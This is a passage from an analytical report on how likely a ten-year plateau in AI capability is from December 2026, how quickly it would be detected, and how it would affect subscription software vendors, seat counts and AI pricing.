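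Governments could remove that temptation within their own borders, but they would have to act together to remove it everywhere. Yegge expects China to restrict access to its strongest models as tightly as the United States. If he is wrong, or if a third country sees a chance to attract business, American software companies would be stuck with old models while foreign rivals used newer ones, which would be worse for them than having no rule. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. Those controls might slow China down, but they give it less reason to cooperate.

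### Rival products from those who have access

If rules restrict access to better models, the companies that hold them can still use them against a software company, which nobody could do in a true plateau because better models wouldn't exist. Yegge imagines the holders selling intelligence "like a vending machine". A customer would describe the software it wanted, and the holder's models would build it on the holder's own servers. The finished program would be ordinary code that runs without the restricted model, so a rule about who may use the model wouldn't necessarily stop anyone from buying software built with it.

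Yegge doubts that most companies would hand over their code and problems. Some would refuse, but any company that rents payroll software already keeps its staff records on another company's servers.

His other objection, the expense, applies to a customer replacing a single subscription, but not to a seller with many customers. Suppose a full substitute for the planning tool in the earlier example cost $10 million to build. A firm that pays $120,000 a year for the tool would need more than 80 years to recover that. An AI developer that sold the substitute to 1,000 such firms at half the price would take in $60 million a year. The developer would still have to find those customers, support them and earn their trust, but the incumbent's engineers would be competing with a company whose model they weren't allowed to use.

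The rule could favour some incumbents. A cybersecurity vendor that qualifies for Mythos can already use a model that an unapproved startup can't. If governments extended such approvals to large, well-supervised companies in other fields, restricted access would protect those companies better than a plateau would, because they would keep improving while newcomers didn't.

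## How likely is a ten-year plateau, and how soon would anyone know?

Neither technical limits nor rules look likely to hold AI near its December 2026 level for ten years. By a rough calculation, the chance is between 1% and 4%. The calculation is rough because the only forecast that gives a probability for a plateau covers just three years, and most of the others address a different question. If AI did stop improving, people could probably tell from the measurements within a year, but they couldn't tell how long the stop would last.

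### What the forecasters predict

*Preparing for the Age of AI*, a report by the German non-profit appliedAI Institute updated in August 2026, directly estimates a 5% chance of a plateau over 36 months. It gives a 50% chance of progress at the recent pace and a 45% chance of faster progress. In its plateau scenario, the best models improve only marginally and most of the change comes from wider use of existing AI, which is close to the definition used here.

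The 5% is a judgement. It could be too low, because the institute leaves out regulation and so doesn't count a plateau imposed by law. It could also be too high. One of the institute's signs of a plateau is that scores on ARC-AGI-2, a test made of unfamiliar puzzles, stagnate below 50%, but the institute itself reports that a Google model had already scored 84.6%.

Hobbs and colleagues call a stall by 2030 plausible, but they assign no probabilities to their OECD scenarios. They mean only that the evidence as of October 2025 couldn't rule a stall out. The experts they consulted had little confidence in their own ability to predict the pace of AI.

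The odds seem much higher in surveys. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked several groups to divide 100% among slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. On average, economists gave slow progress 38.6%, the general public gave it 40.8%, and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) gave it 45.0%.

But "slow" in that survey is far from a plateau. It describes AI that can do half of all freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person a day, write a literature review as well as a capable PhD student, and unload the dishwasher in some homes, all as cheaply and reliably as people do. When the survey began in October 2025, someone who expected years of steady improvement could reasonably have chosen "slow".

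In an earlier survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the average expert expected 28% of the panel to say in 2030 that progress had been slow, and 23% to say it had been rapid (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). A further problem is that the institute presented these predicted vote shares as probabilities, as *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”* (2025) pointed out. If everyone expected 28% of the panel to choose "slow" and 49% to choose "moderate", they might all be nearly certain that "moderate" would win.

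The same panel answered better questions in April and May 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). One was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the institute defined as a system that beats most professionals at nearly all desk work, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100 and, if that happened, a 25% chance that it would happen by 2039. Multiplying the two gives about a 20% chance by 2039, so a typical expert doesn't expect AGI within the decade this report considers.

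The experts didn't expect a plateau either. Their median forecast was that by 2030 AI would complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time, up from 1.5-hour tasks when the survey opened. The public's median forecast for the same milestone was 2037, which implies that task length doubles about every four and a half years. No other group's forecast was closer to a plateau, but it is still a fivefold rise, whereas a plateau would mean less than a twofold one.

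The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, is at the other extreme. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, meaning AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028. They assume in both forecasts that nobody substantially slows AI down on purpose, though they urge developers to do so.

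Their estimates come mostly from extending recent trends, such as the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated. The simple versions give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Extending a trend assumes that it will continue, so these estimates are good evidence about what happens if progress continues but much weaker evidence about whether it will.

### What the sceptics predict

Most prominent sceptics don't predict a ten-year standstill. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has warned since 2023 that generative AI might be a financial dud. In November, Marcus (2026) argued in *The great Generative AI unraveling* that developers use such similar methods that price wars erode their profits, and that models are still unreliable. He accepts that models may be improving, but doubts that they will improve fast enough to justify the investment. He is forecasting a crash, which would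 slow AI but not necessarily stop it.

In *The End of AI Exponentiation*, Kebande (2026) lists shortages of data, energy and money, but expects progress to continue under those constraints. According to Constantin's *Stanford AI100 report* (2026), a Stanford study found that scaling, or building ever larger models, is running into limits. Other methods could take over, as they did when OpenAI's pretraining stalled.

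Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta, comes closer. The appliedAI Institute lists him among the experts who think today's transformer design is insufficient. If he is right, AI might stall until somebody makes a different design work. He is now at AMI Labs, a new company trying to do that.

The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, asked 350 foreign-policy experts about AI in 2035, nearly the end of the decade in question. *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* reports that 46% expected only a few organisations or countries to be able to build frontier AI, while 54% expected dozens. The think tank explains the split by saying that the first group expects bigger models to keep getting better and the second expects breakthroughs to make frontier models cheap, so neither group expects a stall.

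### How far to trust them

Most forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with actual progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts somewhat less. Only the heads of AI companies mostly overestimated it, and only slightly.

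Todd's own forecasts show how large the errors were. In August 2025 he predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score reached 94% in September 2026. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

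This is a good reason to lower the roughly 40% probability that Karger's respondents gave to slow progress. It is a weaker reason to lower the probability of a complete stop, because cautious forecasts will score worst in any period of fast progress and would have scored best during a stall.

Forecasts also seem to follow the news. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023 − 2026* (2026) collects dated predictions and finds that people moved their AGI dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. Over a longer period, forecasters have usually been too optimistic. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites research on their habit of predicting that AGI is 15 to 25 years away, and leaves open whether today's shorter timelines are better founded.

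Outcomes with a low estimated probability are also worth taking seriously. In August, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress 1.7-fold by November. After reading METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI was speeding up progress by that much.

### From three years to ten

A three-year figure can't answer the ten-year question, because a plateau that lasts until August 2029 might end the following month. To reach ten years it has to survive about seven more. Suppose that in each of those years there is a chance h that progress resumes. The probability of a ten-year plateau is then

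P = 5% × (1 − h)⁷

With h = 10%, a plateau has a 90% chance of lasting through each year and a 48% chance of lasting all seven, so P is about 2.4%. The table also shows P for someone who thinks the appliedAI Institute's 5% should be 15%.

| Yearly chance that progress resumes (h) | Chance of surviving seven more years | Ten-year plateau, starting from 5% | Starting from 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 87% | 4.3% | 13% |
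| 5% | 70% | 3.5% | 10% |
| 10% | 48% | 2.4% | 7.2% |
| 20% | 21% | 1.0% | 3.1% |
| 30% | 8% | 0.4% | 1.2% |

Nobody has measured h, so every value in the first column is an assumption. The right value depends on why AI stopped improving. If investors had withdrawn their money, h would be fairly large, because in any year they could return or a developer could find a cheaper method. It would also be fairly large under a voluntary agreement between developers, which could also collapse in any year. It would be small if today's whole approach had reached its limit and nobody knew what to try next, or if the major powers had signed a treaty that provided for inspections and kept to it.

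When the cause of a plateau is unknown, a long one is more likely than the average h suggests. Suppose half of all three-year plateaus are financial, with h = 30%, and half come from a fundamental ceiling, with h = 2%. Using the average h of 16% puts the chance of a ten-year plateau at 1.5%. Calculating the chance for each case and then averaging gives 2.4%, because plateaus caused by a fundamental ceiling account for nearly all the long ones.

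A stall could also begin later, which is arguably more likely, since OpenAI forecast that its spending growth would slow from about 2028. A later stall would raise the chance that AI is not improving in 2036, but not the chance that it is still near its present level. If progress continued at METR's latest rate until a stall began in December 2027, models would have about ten times today's time horizon.

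### What earlier stalls suggest

AI has had two long slumps, known as AI winters. The first lasted from about 1974 to 1980, after the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a scathing review of the field for a British research council. The second lasted from about 1987 to 1993, when companies lost interest in expert systems, programs that followed rules written by specialists. If stalls last six years on average, h is about one in six, and the ten-year probability is 1.4%.

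The two AI winters are a very small sample, and they were slumps in funding and reputation more than in research. In 1989, during the second winter, LeCun and his colleagues trained a neural network to read handwritten postcodes, using a forerunner of today's methods. AI companies also have far more paying customers now than they did then. The winters are therefore a fair guide to how long investors might stay away, but they are weak evidence about whether AI would stop improving during that time.

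Natural spoken dialogue with computers took much longer. Pieraccini (2026), in *The AI Illusion*, recalls that in the 1990s he and many others in speech technology thought it was a few years away, and went on thinking so for decades. It took nearly thirty more years and "a completely different technology". A stall of that length would put h at about 3% and the ten-year probability at about 4%. Speech recognition kept getting more accurate during those years, so this was a long delay rather than a standstill. But it is the best warning of what might happen if LeCun is right about transformers.

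The most extreme case is the OECD paper's comparison, airliner speed, which has barely changed in more than sixty years. Drag rises steeply near the speed of sound, so flying faster burns much more fuel. Concorde carried passengers faster than sound, but the flights were so expensive that airlines gave them up in 2003. AI could level off in the same way if customers refused to pay for better models. However, nobody has found an equivalent of the sound barrier for AI. Unlike faster aeroplanes, better models also help researchers develop their successors.

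Computer processors show how a single measure of progress can mislead. In 2004, Intel sold a chip that ran at 3.8 billion cycles a second, and the fastest desktop chips today reach about 6 billion in short bursts. Heat limited further increases, so engineers put several processors on each chip, and computers kept getting faster at work that could be split among them. Similarly, reasoning kept OpenAI's models improving during a long stall in pretraining loss.

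Most of these cases fit an h between 2% and 20%, which gives the range of 1–4%. The lower half of that range seems more likely, because AI has several independent ways to improve and people have strong reasons to look for more.

### How quickly a stop would show

If time horizons stopped growing, METR's latest trend would predict horizons 1.8 times as long as the actual ones after three months, 3.2 times as long after six and ten times as long after twelve. METR's estimates for single models are rough, so the three-month gap could easily be noise, but it would be very hard to attribute a tenfold gap across several developers' models to noise.

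A slowdown takes longer to recognise than a complete stop. If the pace halved, horizons would be about a third of their trend level after a year, a gap that a complete stop would produce in six months. An observer might need another year to tell whether progress was still slowing or had settled at the new pace.

False alarms are also likely. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI's scores on Epoch's index rose by less than half the amount that the definition of a plateau allows over a decade. Four months after GPT-4o, OpenAI released o1, and the company's scores began to climb steeply.

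Some tests would show a plateau even if AI kept improving. The best score on FrontierMath can rise by at most another six points, so it will look flat in 2027 even if AI becomes far better at mathematics. METR's tests had the same problem until it added longer tasks in November. Anyone watching for a plateau has to keep replacing the tests, and then check whether a drop in scores comes from the models or from harder questions.

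Outsiders who see only released models can misjudge the pace of progress. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's public models alone could support the view that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. He thinks the internal models rule that out, and including them raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7-fold to 1.9-fold. If developers withheld more of their best work, outsiders could see a plateau that didn't exist. They could also miss a real one. Anthropic's unreleased model was about four months ahead of its public ones in November, so the company could keep releasing better models for a while after its research had stalled.

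| What to watch | Would count for a plateau | Would count against |
|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizons | Less than 1.8-fold growth in a year, on tasks long enough to test the best models | Doubling every seven months or faster |
| Best score on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index | Nothing above about 192, released or not | One model clearly above 192 |
| Pretraining loss and finished models' scores | Both flat at several developers | Either one still improving |
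| Unreleased models | Independent evaluators inside the companies find them no better than public ones | A widening lead over public models |
| Epoch's office tasks | The best models fail the same tasks for the same reasons a year later | A manager would accept most of the work |
| Moving a company's records between vendors | Agents still need engineers to find their errors | Agents do it correctly without supervision |

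Developers' budgets are a weaker sign of a plateau. Cuts in spending on training might mean that bigger models were no longer worth the money, or that developers had found cheaper ways to make good ones. Several years of cuts to experiments would be stronger evidence.

The second row offers the quickest test. At Anthropic's recent pace, a model would pass 192, the highest score the plateau definition allows, around February 2027. One such model would refute the claim that AI will stay near its current level for ten years, though outsiders would not know until someone published the score.

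Confirming a ten-year plateau would take the whole decade. Suppose AI made no progress in 2027 and everyone agreed it had stopped. If the chance of progress resuming were 15% each year (h = 15%), the chance of nine more flat years would still be only 23%.

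## Would customers still replace their software if AI stopped improving?

If AI stopped improving in December 2026, companies would keep replacing software and cutting seats for years. A freeze would limit how much business a vendor could eventually lose, which would be enough to keep some vendors healthy but would only slow the decline of others.

### How a technology spreads after it stops improving

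Factories took about forty years to get most of the benefit of electric power, as the economic historian Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but around 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power that drove American factory machines. They supplied about half by 1920, and manufacturing productivity rose steeply over the next decade.

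Much of the delay came from the factories. In an old factory, a single steam engine turned a long shaft under the ceiling, and each machine drew its power from the shaft through a belt. At first, owners replaced only the steam engine, with one large electric motor, which saved a little fuel. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange the machines in the order the work required, in a light single-storey building with no shafts to hold up. But few owners would tear down a working factory to do this, so many waited until the old one wore out.

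Motors improved and electricity got cheaper during those years, so this isn't a pure example of a technology that stopped improving. But even with better motors, people still had to rearrange the machines.

A company that adds an AI agent to its existing procedures gets only part of the benefit. The agent may draft a purchase order in a minute, but the order still waits two days for a manager's approval. To gain more, the company has to decide which orders don't need a manager, connect the agent to its supplier records and learn from experience which mistakes the agent makes, all of which it could do with the models it already has.

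One software company's experience shows how long the learning takes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that sells customer-support software by subscription. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer asked them to double their output within a year, measured in pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code). The average active developer took ten months to go from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, even though the company put no limit on what developers could spend on AI tools.

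When a developer first took up AI, output rose by only about 12%. The gain was larger among people who had used it more, and by April 2026 He and colleagues put it at about 1.5-fold, after allowing for whatever was changing for everyone at the company. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing. (Productive people may simply use AI more, so heavy use may not have caused all of that.)

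Three new AI models came out during the study, and AI users didn't pull further ahead of non-users after any of them. This is consistent with the gains coming more from practice than from better models, in which case they could continue even if AI stopped improving. But the test is weak, because only 36 developers were still working without AI by the last release, and the comparison would miss any improvement that reached everybody in the same month. The average developer's gain also grew only modestly, from 1.32-fold after three months to 1.41-fold after nine.

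Surveys suggest that many companies are still adding AI to their existing software instead of replacing it. The marketing-technology newsletter chiefmartec reported that 85.4% of marketing teams used AI to enhance what their software already did, while only 30.1% were replacing any of its functions. Software developers are further along, with more than 70% using AI daily, according to a Stack Overflow survey that He and colleagues cite.

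A freeze might speed up some replacements. While models improve every few months, a company has good reason to put off building its own software, because next year's model will probably do the job better. If AI stopped improving, the company would gain much less by waiting. Customers could then build on AI with confidence, which is the same advantage that software companies are said to gain from a plateau.

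### Code is only part of a substitute

AI has made writing code much faster and finishing software only somewhat faster. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier, because developers from the same year might also have been using AI undetected.

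Developers who had adopted every kind of AI tool, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code and saved 2.8 times as many sets of changes. But they worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and released only 1.3 times as many finished versions.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the drop-off to the people who still have to review the code and get it ready for release. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and this human effort is 0.25, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified version of their model, with one stage and equal weights, shows what that implies:

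Y = (½ · X⁻³ + ½ · H⁻³)^(−1/3)

X is the amount of code, H is the human work of checking and releasing it, and Y is finished software. All three start at 1. The exponent −3 follows from the elasticity, since (0.25 − 1) / 0.25 = −3. If the company had unlimited code but H stayed at 1, X⁻³ would shrink to zero and Y would rise only to the cube root of 2, or about 1.26, giving the company just 26% more software.

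A company can loosen this limit without better models by letting AI do more of the checking. In the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. This is encouraging, but developers reverse only the changes they know to be bad, and a security flaw can go unnoticed for years. Human reviewers were also looking less closely. The share of pull requests they commented on fell from about 39% to 21%.

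In the same study, adopting AI raised a developer's output by 44% in code collections started since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% gain could be due to chance. The newer collections also used more modern programming tools, which may explain part of the difference. An established vendor's product is mostly old code, while a newcomer's is all new. If the pattern holds elsewhere, AI at its present level helps new rivals more than established vendors.

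Those rivals still have to find customers. Demirer and colleagues studied four places where people download software, including Apple's and Google's app stores. More new apps appeared from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't increase at any of the four, and a growing share never found even a modest audience. Delay may explain some of this, since agents that work alone became widely available only in mid-2025 and code can take months to ship (Quartz, 2026).

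The study covers neither business software nor programs that companies build for themselves. A startup selling payroll software would probably struggle even more than an app maker to win customers' trust. A company that builds its own tool doesn't have that problem, because it can tell its staff to use the tool.

### Building instead of renting

Some small companies have already replaced subscription software with apps built using AI. PYMNTS's *SMBs Swap Pricey SaaS Contracts for AI-Built Apps* (2026), summarising reporting by The Information, describes five firms with 20 to 70 staff that left Salesforce or HubSpot in the first half of 2026 and cut their software costs by 40–80%. 李's *美国小企业掀起Salesforce“退订潮”，用AI自建软件大幅压缩成本*, a Chinese account of the same reporting, gives details of four of the firms.

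| Company | Staff | Software it dropped | Reported saving per year | Yearly cost of the new app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenleaf Management (property) | about 55 | Salesforce, Entrata, Yardi | about $100,000 | about $3,600 |
| Seattle Seawolves (rugby) | 70 | Salesforce, AXS ticketing | about $100,000 | – |
| Hank AI (medical software) | 24 | Salesforce | about $39,500 | about $500 |
| Atonom (startup) | 45 | Salesforce | about $38,800 | about $1,200 |

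(The savings for the last two are the old $40,000 contract minus the expected cost of the new app.)

The new costs look implausibly low because they can't include much staff time. At the Seawolves, four engineers spent four months building the app. If each engineer costs $150,000 a year, their work cost $200,000, or two years of savings. The team's owner also says revenue has risen about 25% since the season began in March, but a rugby team's revenue depends on many things besides its ticketing software.

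Subscribing to software takes staff time too. Greenleaf had been paying a full-time employee and an outside consultant just to look after its Salesforce account. One of its partners called the product "super complex" and said the firm was "only using a little piece of it", according to EMARKETER's *Custom AI-coded apps help small firms trim SaaS expenses*. A firm like that only has to copy the features it uses to replace Salesforce.

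The same reasoning applies to the planning tool from the earlier examples, which costs a firm with 200 users $120,000 a year. A full copy would cost one customer far too much, but suppose the firm could pay programmers $500,000 to write just the parts it uses, then spend $110,000 a year on upkeep, which covers half an engineer's time, hosting and security checks. The table shows the cost over five years, using Evans's estimate that AI makes code about ten times cheaper to produce. The other figures are invented.

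| Over five years | Rent | Build by hand | Build with AI | Build with AI, which also halves upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subscription | $600,000 | – | – | – |
| Writing the program | – | $500,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Upkeep | – | $550,000 | $550,000 | $275,000 |
| Total | $600,000 | $1,050,000 | $600,000 | $325,000 |

Cheap code turns replacing software from a project that loses money into one that breaks even. After that, the decision depends almost entirely on the cost of upkeep, and even cheaper code would hardly matter. Upkeep could keep getting cheaper even if AI stopped improving, as companies learned to use existing models for testing and repairs, and as other businesses sold ready-made hosting and security for AI-built programs.

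AI tools also cost money. At the company that He and colleagues studied, spending on one coding agent rose from $42 to $856 a month per developer, or more than $10,000 a year. That is small compared with an engineer's salary, but several times what Atonom expects to pay to run its whole customer database.

In DevOps Paradox's *Should You Vibe Code Your Own CRM?* (2026), Salesforce executive Eddie Cliff argues that a homemade customer relationship management (CRM) system looks great at first, but a month later colleagues need access, a new feature has broken an old one and somebody has to maintain it. Salesforce has an obvious interest in warning people about this upkeep. The host, Darin Pope, thinks a homemade version is still worth building because it shows a company what it needs before it talks to a vendor. That could help Salesforce win the customer back, though the customer might also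 find that it needs little of what Salesforce sells.

An article in INSEAD Knowledge, a business school publication, argues that large companies buy software largely to transfer risk. A vendor of personnel software takes on some of the legal responsibility for handling personal data and supplies certificates that auditors accept. If a homemade system leaks employees' records, the company has no vendor to sue or to provide a fix. That protection doesn't depend on how capable AI is, so large companies would still have this reason to buy software if AI stopped improving, and also if it improved a good deal more.

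The French drug maker Sanofi, with about 75,000 employees, is trying anyway. Its chief digital officer told The Information that it was cutting its use of ServiceNow, whose software handles internal requests such as reports of broken equipment. He said Sanofi wants AI agents to take over 80% of the work that ServiceNow, other software and outside contractors now do, saving at least $10 million a year. He admitted to considerable resistance within his own team. Sanofi is also using software from a startup, Elementum, and keeping the data in Snowflake, so part of ServiceNow's revenue would go to other software companies.

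Reports like these make replacing software look more successful than it is, because a firm that spent four months building a customer database and gave up is unlikely to tell a journalist. It is also too early to know how many of these firms will go back to their old vendors. Hank AI and Atonom dropped Salesforce only in January 2026, and the worst problems with homemade software tend to appear when the person who built it leaves.

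In the best-known case, it is less clear than it first seemed whether Klarna, a Swedish payments company, replaced Salesforce with AI. *SaaS Isn't Dead. Sameness Is* (Fowler, 2026) points out that the story spread regardless of whether Klarna had replaced the system or only brought together the data underneath it.

Fowler expects companies to go on paying others to host and secure important software, keep the authoritative data, follow changes in regulation and provide support when something breaks. But he doubts people will go on assuming that ten thousand companies should all use much the same application. Vendors standardised their products because variations were expensive to write, and AI has made them cheap. He envisions one vendor running a shared service beneath ten thousand different applications. A vendor could begin that change with today's models, and a freeze in AI progress would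 give it time to finish.

### Agents that need fewer seats

*Software and data firms rush to meet customers inside the chatbot* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Salesforce and Anthropic announced "Claudeforce", which lets salespeople look up customer records by asking Claude instead of clicking through Salesforce's screens. The records stay with Salesforce, but people have less reason to open its software.

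Anthropic's own sales team reportedly works in a similar way. A second-hand account of a conference talk, ontargetish's *Anthropic runs six-tool sales stack*, describes a team that still uses Salesforce and five other ordinary products. Claude enters the data and the salespeople approve it. If a leading AI developer hasn't built its own customer database, that is a good sign for Salesforce as a place to keep records, but fewer people may need a login if Claude enters the data.

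According to The Information's *Why Salesforce and Figma Are Placing Opposing Bets*, Salesforce seems unafraid of customers reaching its data through a chatbot, while Figma, which makes design software, wants a different future. Their products explain much of the difference. Salesforce holds records that an agent has to consult. Figma's main attraction is the screen designers work on, so it has more to lose if they work elsewhere.

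A customer can renew its software and still pay less for it. If the firm with the planning tool renews for 150 people instead of 200 at the same price per person, the vendor keeps the customer but only 75% of the revenue. Net revenue retention measures this loss by dividing this year's revenue from last year's customers by what they paid last year. Investors who worry about seats often hear instead that customers are still renewing, which 李 reports is how Salesforce and ServiceNow both defend themselves.

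Even net revenue retention can hide a fall in seats. If a vendor lost a quarter of its seats but raised the price per seat from $50 to about $67, its net revenue retention would still be 100%. To see how agents are affecting seats, an investor would need the number of seats and the price per seat separately.

The figures also lag. A customer who signed a three-year contract in 2025 may be unable to reduce its seats until 2028, even if many are idle. Steady renewals in 2026 therefore reflect what customers thought of AI when they last signed more than what they think now.

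*The SaaSpocalypse that wasn't*, a commentary by Henriques, Sonnenfeld and Tian (2026), offers better evidence for the optimists. Yearly recurring revenue from Salesforce's own AI agents rose from $100 million to $1.5 billion within 18 months of their launch, so evidently many customers prefer to buy agents from their existing vendor. The commentary argues that cheap AI makes Salesforce's data more valuable, since an agent closing a sale needs the customer's history and somewhere to store the contract. That is persuasive for a company with decades of records and thousands of users, but Greenleaf and the Seawolves left Salesforce even though they had records there too.

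According to The Information's *Why the SaaSpocalypse Isn’t Over For Workday*, AI seems unlikely to completely replace Workday, which keeps companies' staff and financial records, but may limit its growth. Some of Workday's customers already use agents from other companies.

A freeze would help most here, because it would limit how many seats a vendor could lose to AI. Suppose that today's models could do the work of 30% of a vendor's users once customers had fully reorganised around them. If that reorganisation took ten years, the vendor would lose about 3.5% of its seats a year. If customers also added staff at about 3.6% a year, the vendor would end the decade with as many seats as it started with. If AI kept improving, the 30% would keep rising, and hiring would be less and less likely to make up for the loss.

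But the vendor would still have lost a decade of growth. Customers may also hire more slowly than that, if Uber's and Snowflake's plans to grow without adding staff are typical.

The research firm Gartner has a similar estimate. It expects agents to put $234 billion of spending on business software at risk by 2030, or roughly 20% of the total, according to PYMNTS. If customers withdrew all of it over four years, spending would fall by about 5% a year, not counting any growth. But some of that spending may not be lost, and Fowler notes that Gartner describes the change as a metamorphosis more than an apocalypse.

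### Which products a freeze would protect

Bain's *Will Agentic AI Disrupt SaaS?* (2025) sorts software by how far AI can take over what the user does and how easily an outsider's AI can take over what the software does. It lists six indicators for each. By these indicators, AI can take over more of the user's work when tasks are repetitive, exceptions are few and mistakes do little harm. An outsider's AI can more easily replace the software when the product works the same way across an industry, holds little exclusive data and faces few regulations.

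Combining the two gives four groups. Clinical-trial software is low on both, and Bain considers it a stronghold for incumbents. Task boards such as monday.com's still need people to do the work, but outside agents can easily reach into them, so spending on them shrinks. In insurance-claims software, AI can do much of the work, but only the incumbent has the data and rules. Simple customer support, invoice processing and timesheet approval are high on both, and any company might win those markets.

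Bain sells advice to software companies, so it has a commercial interest in telling them that "obsolescence is optional". It also based these groups on its own judgement and did not test them against which products customers later dropped. But the indicators are useful for thinking about a freeze, because many of them could change even if AI didn't. Customers will tidy their data and write down rules that used to exist only in employees' heads. Engineers will improve the standard connections that agents use to reach other companies' software. A product that looks safe in 2026 could therefore move into a more dangerous group by 2030, even without better models.

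Selland (2026), an industry analyst, divides the market more simply in *The SaaSpocalypse May Be Overstated, But It’s Not Wrong*, separating personal software, such as word processors and presentation tools, from enterprise software that coordinates many people and departments. He thinks customers will replace personal software first, because one person can decide to switch and switching costs little. Enterprise systems such as Salesforce and Workday are safer for now, but he expects them to lose business one workflow at a time and warns against mistaking that slow decline for stability.

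His evidence for the first half comes partly from his own habits. He discloses that he is an enthusiastic customer of Anthropic, and he now makes documents, spreadsheets and slides with Claude. But when an employee stops using the company's presentation software, that doesn't cancel the company's subscription. Companies often buy such tools for thousands of people, so the vendor's revenue could stay steady for years after people lose interest.

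ZoomInfo's *The SaaSpocalypse is real, if you're not a system of record* (2026) reports that small companies were dropping point solutions (products that do one job) at four times the previous year's rate, which fits the general pattern. ZoomInfo is itself a software vendor, though, and a fourfold rise from a low base may still be a small number. Comms With AI's *Comms SaaSpocalypse* (2026) describes the same split on a smaller scale. Its author had Claude build five desktop tools and cancelled Notion, a program for notes and documents, but kept QuickBooks for the accounts.

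A payroll vendor could shrink during a freeze without losing any customers, as the second half of Selland's argument implies. Payroll systems often include extras that Bain considers easy to copy, such as forms for approving hours. A customer could move those extras to an agent and keep using the vendor for the payroll calculation.

Today's agents can't move the core records unsupervised, but a rival's engineers could use AI to write a program that exports records from a popular payroll system, then reuse it for every customer who wants to leave. Switching could therefore become cheaper even if AI stopped improving, though customers would still have to retrain their staff and satisfy their auditors.

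The table below puts these considerations together. The last column is a judgement about a freeze that starts in December 2026.

| Type of software | Cost of switching | Data and regulation | Checking the result | After ten flat years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple tools for one user (charts, forms, notes) | Low | Little of either | Easy, the user can see it | Mostly replaced |
| Documents and slides | Low for a person, higher for a company | Files in common formats | Fairly easy | Slow decline, as contracts come up for renewal |
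| Task boards and request handling | Moderate | Some history and access rights | Mixed | Slow decline, mainly through lost seats |
| Customer databases | Low for a small firm, high for a large one | Long histories, privacy law | Mixed | Many small customers leave, large ones stay with fewer seats |
| Accounting and payroll | High | Legal records, strict rules | Totals are easy to check, but errors are costly | Core protected, extras lost |
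| Specialist regulated software, such as for clinical trials | Very high | Exclusive data, strict rules | Hard, needs experts | Well protected |

A freeze would help the vendors in the last row less than their strong position suggests, because they would probably be fairly safe for some time even if AI kept improving. It would also do little for those in the first row, whose products today's models can already replace. The vendors in between would gain the most, especially those that sell customer databases or request handling to large companies. Their customers are slow to leave, and if agents remained limited in what they can do, many of those customers' employees would still need a login in 2036.

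## Who would keep the profits if every company had the same AI?

A vendor that kept its customers through a plateau would still have to pay for the AI in its product, which lowers its profit margin. That AI would probably keep getting cheaper, which would restore most of the lost margin. But rivals would get the same cheap AI, so over ten years vendors would probably pass most of the saving on to customers.

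### How fast a fixed capability gets cheaper

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Epoch AI's Roodman and Bye (2026) found the steepest fall. The lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games fell 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, over about three years. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 cost about 30 cents a question to score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

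The price of a given level of performance drops 66% a quarter when that level is new, but 32% a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers can briefly charge a premium for a new level, until competitors reach it. In a plateau no new levels would appear, so all prices would eventually fall at the slower rate, which is still 4.7-fold a year.

Other studies find slower price declines. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates that prices fell five- to tenfold a year for the best-value models. About threefold of that came from better methods, and the rest from cheaper chips and stronger competition. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) finds that the price of a given capability fell 71% a year on OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers buy access to many companies' models.

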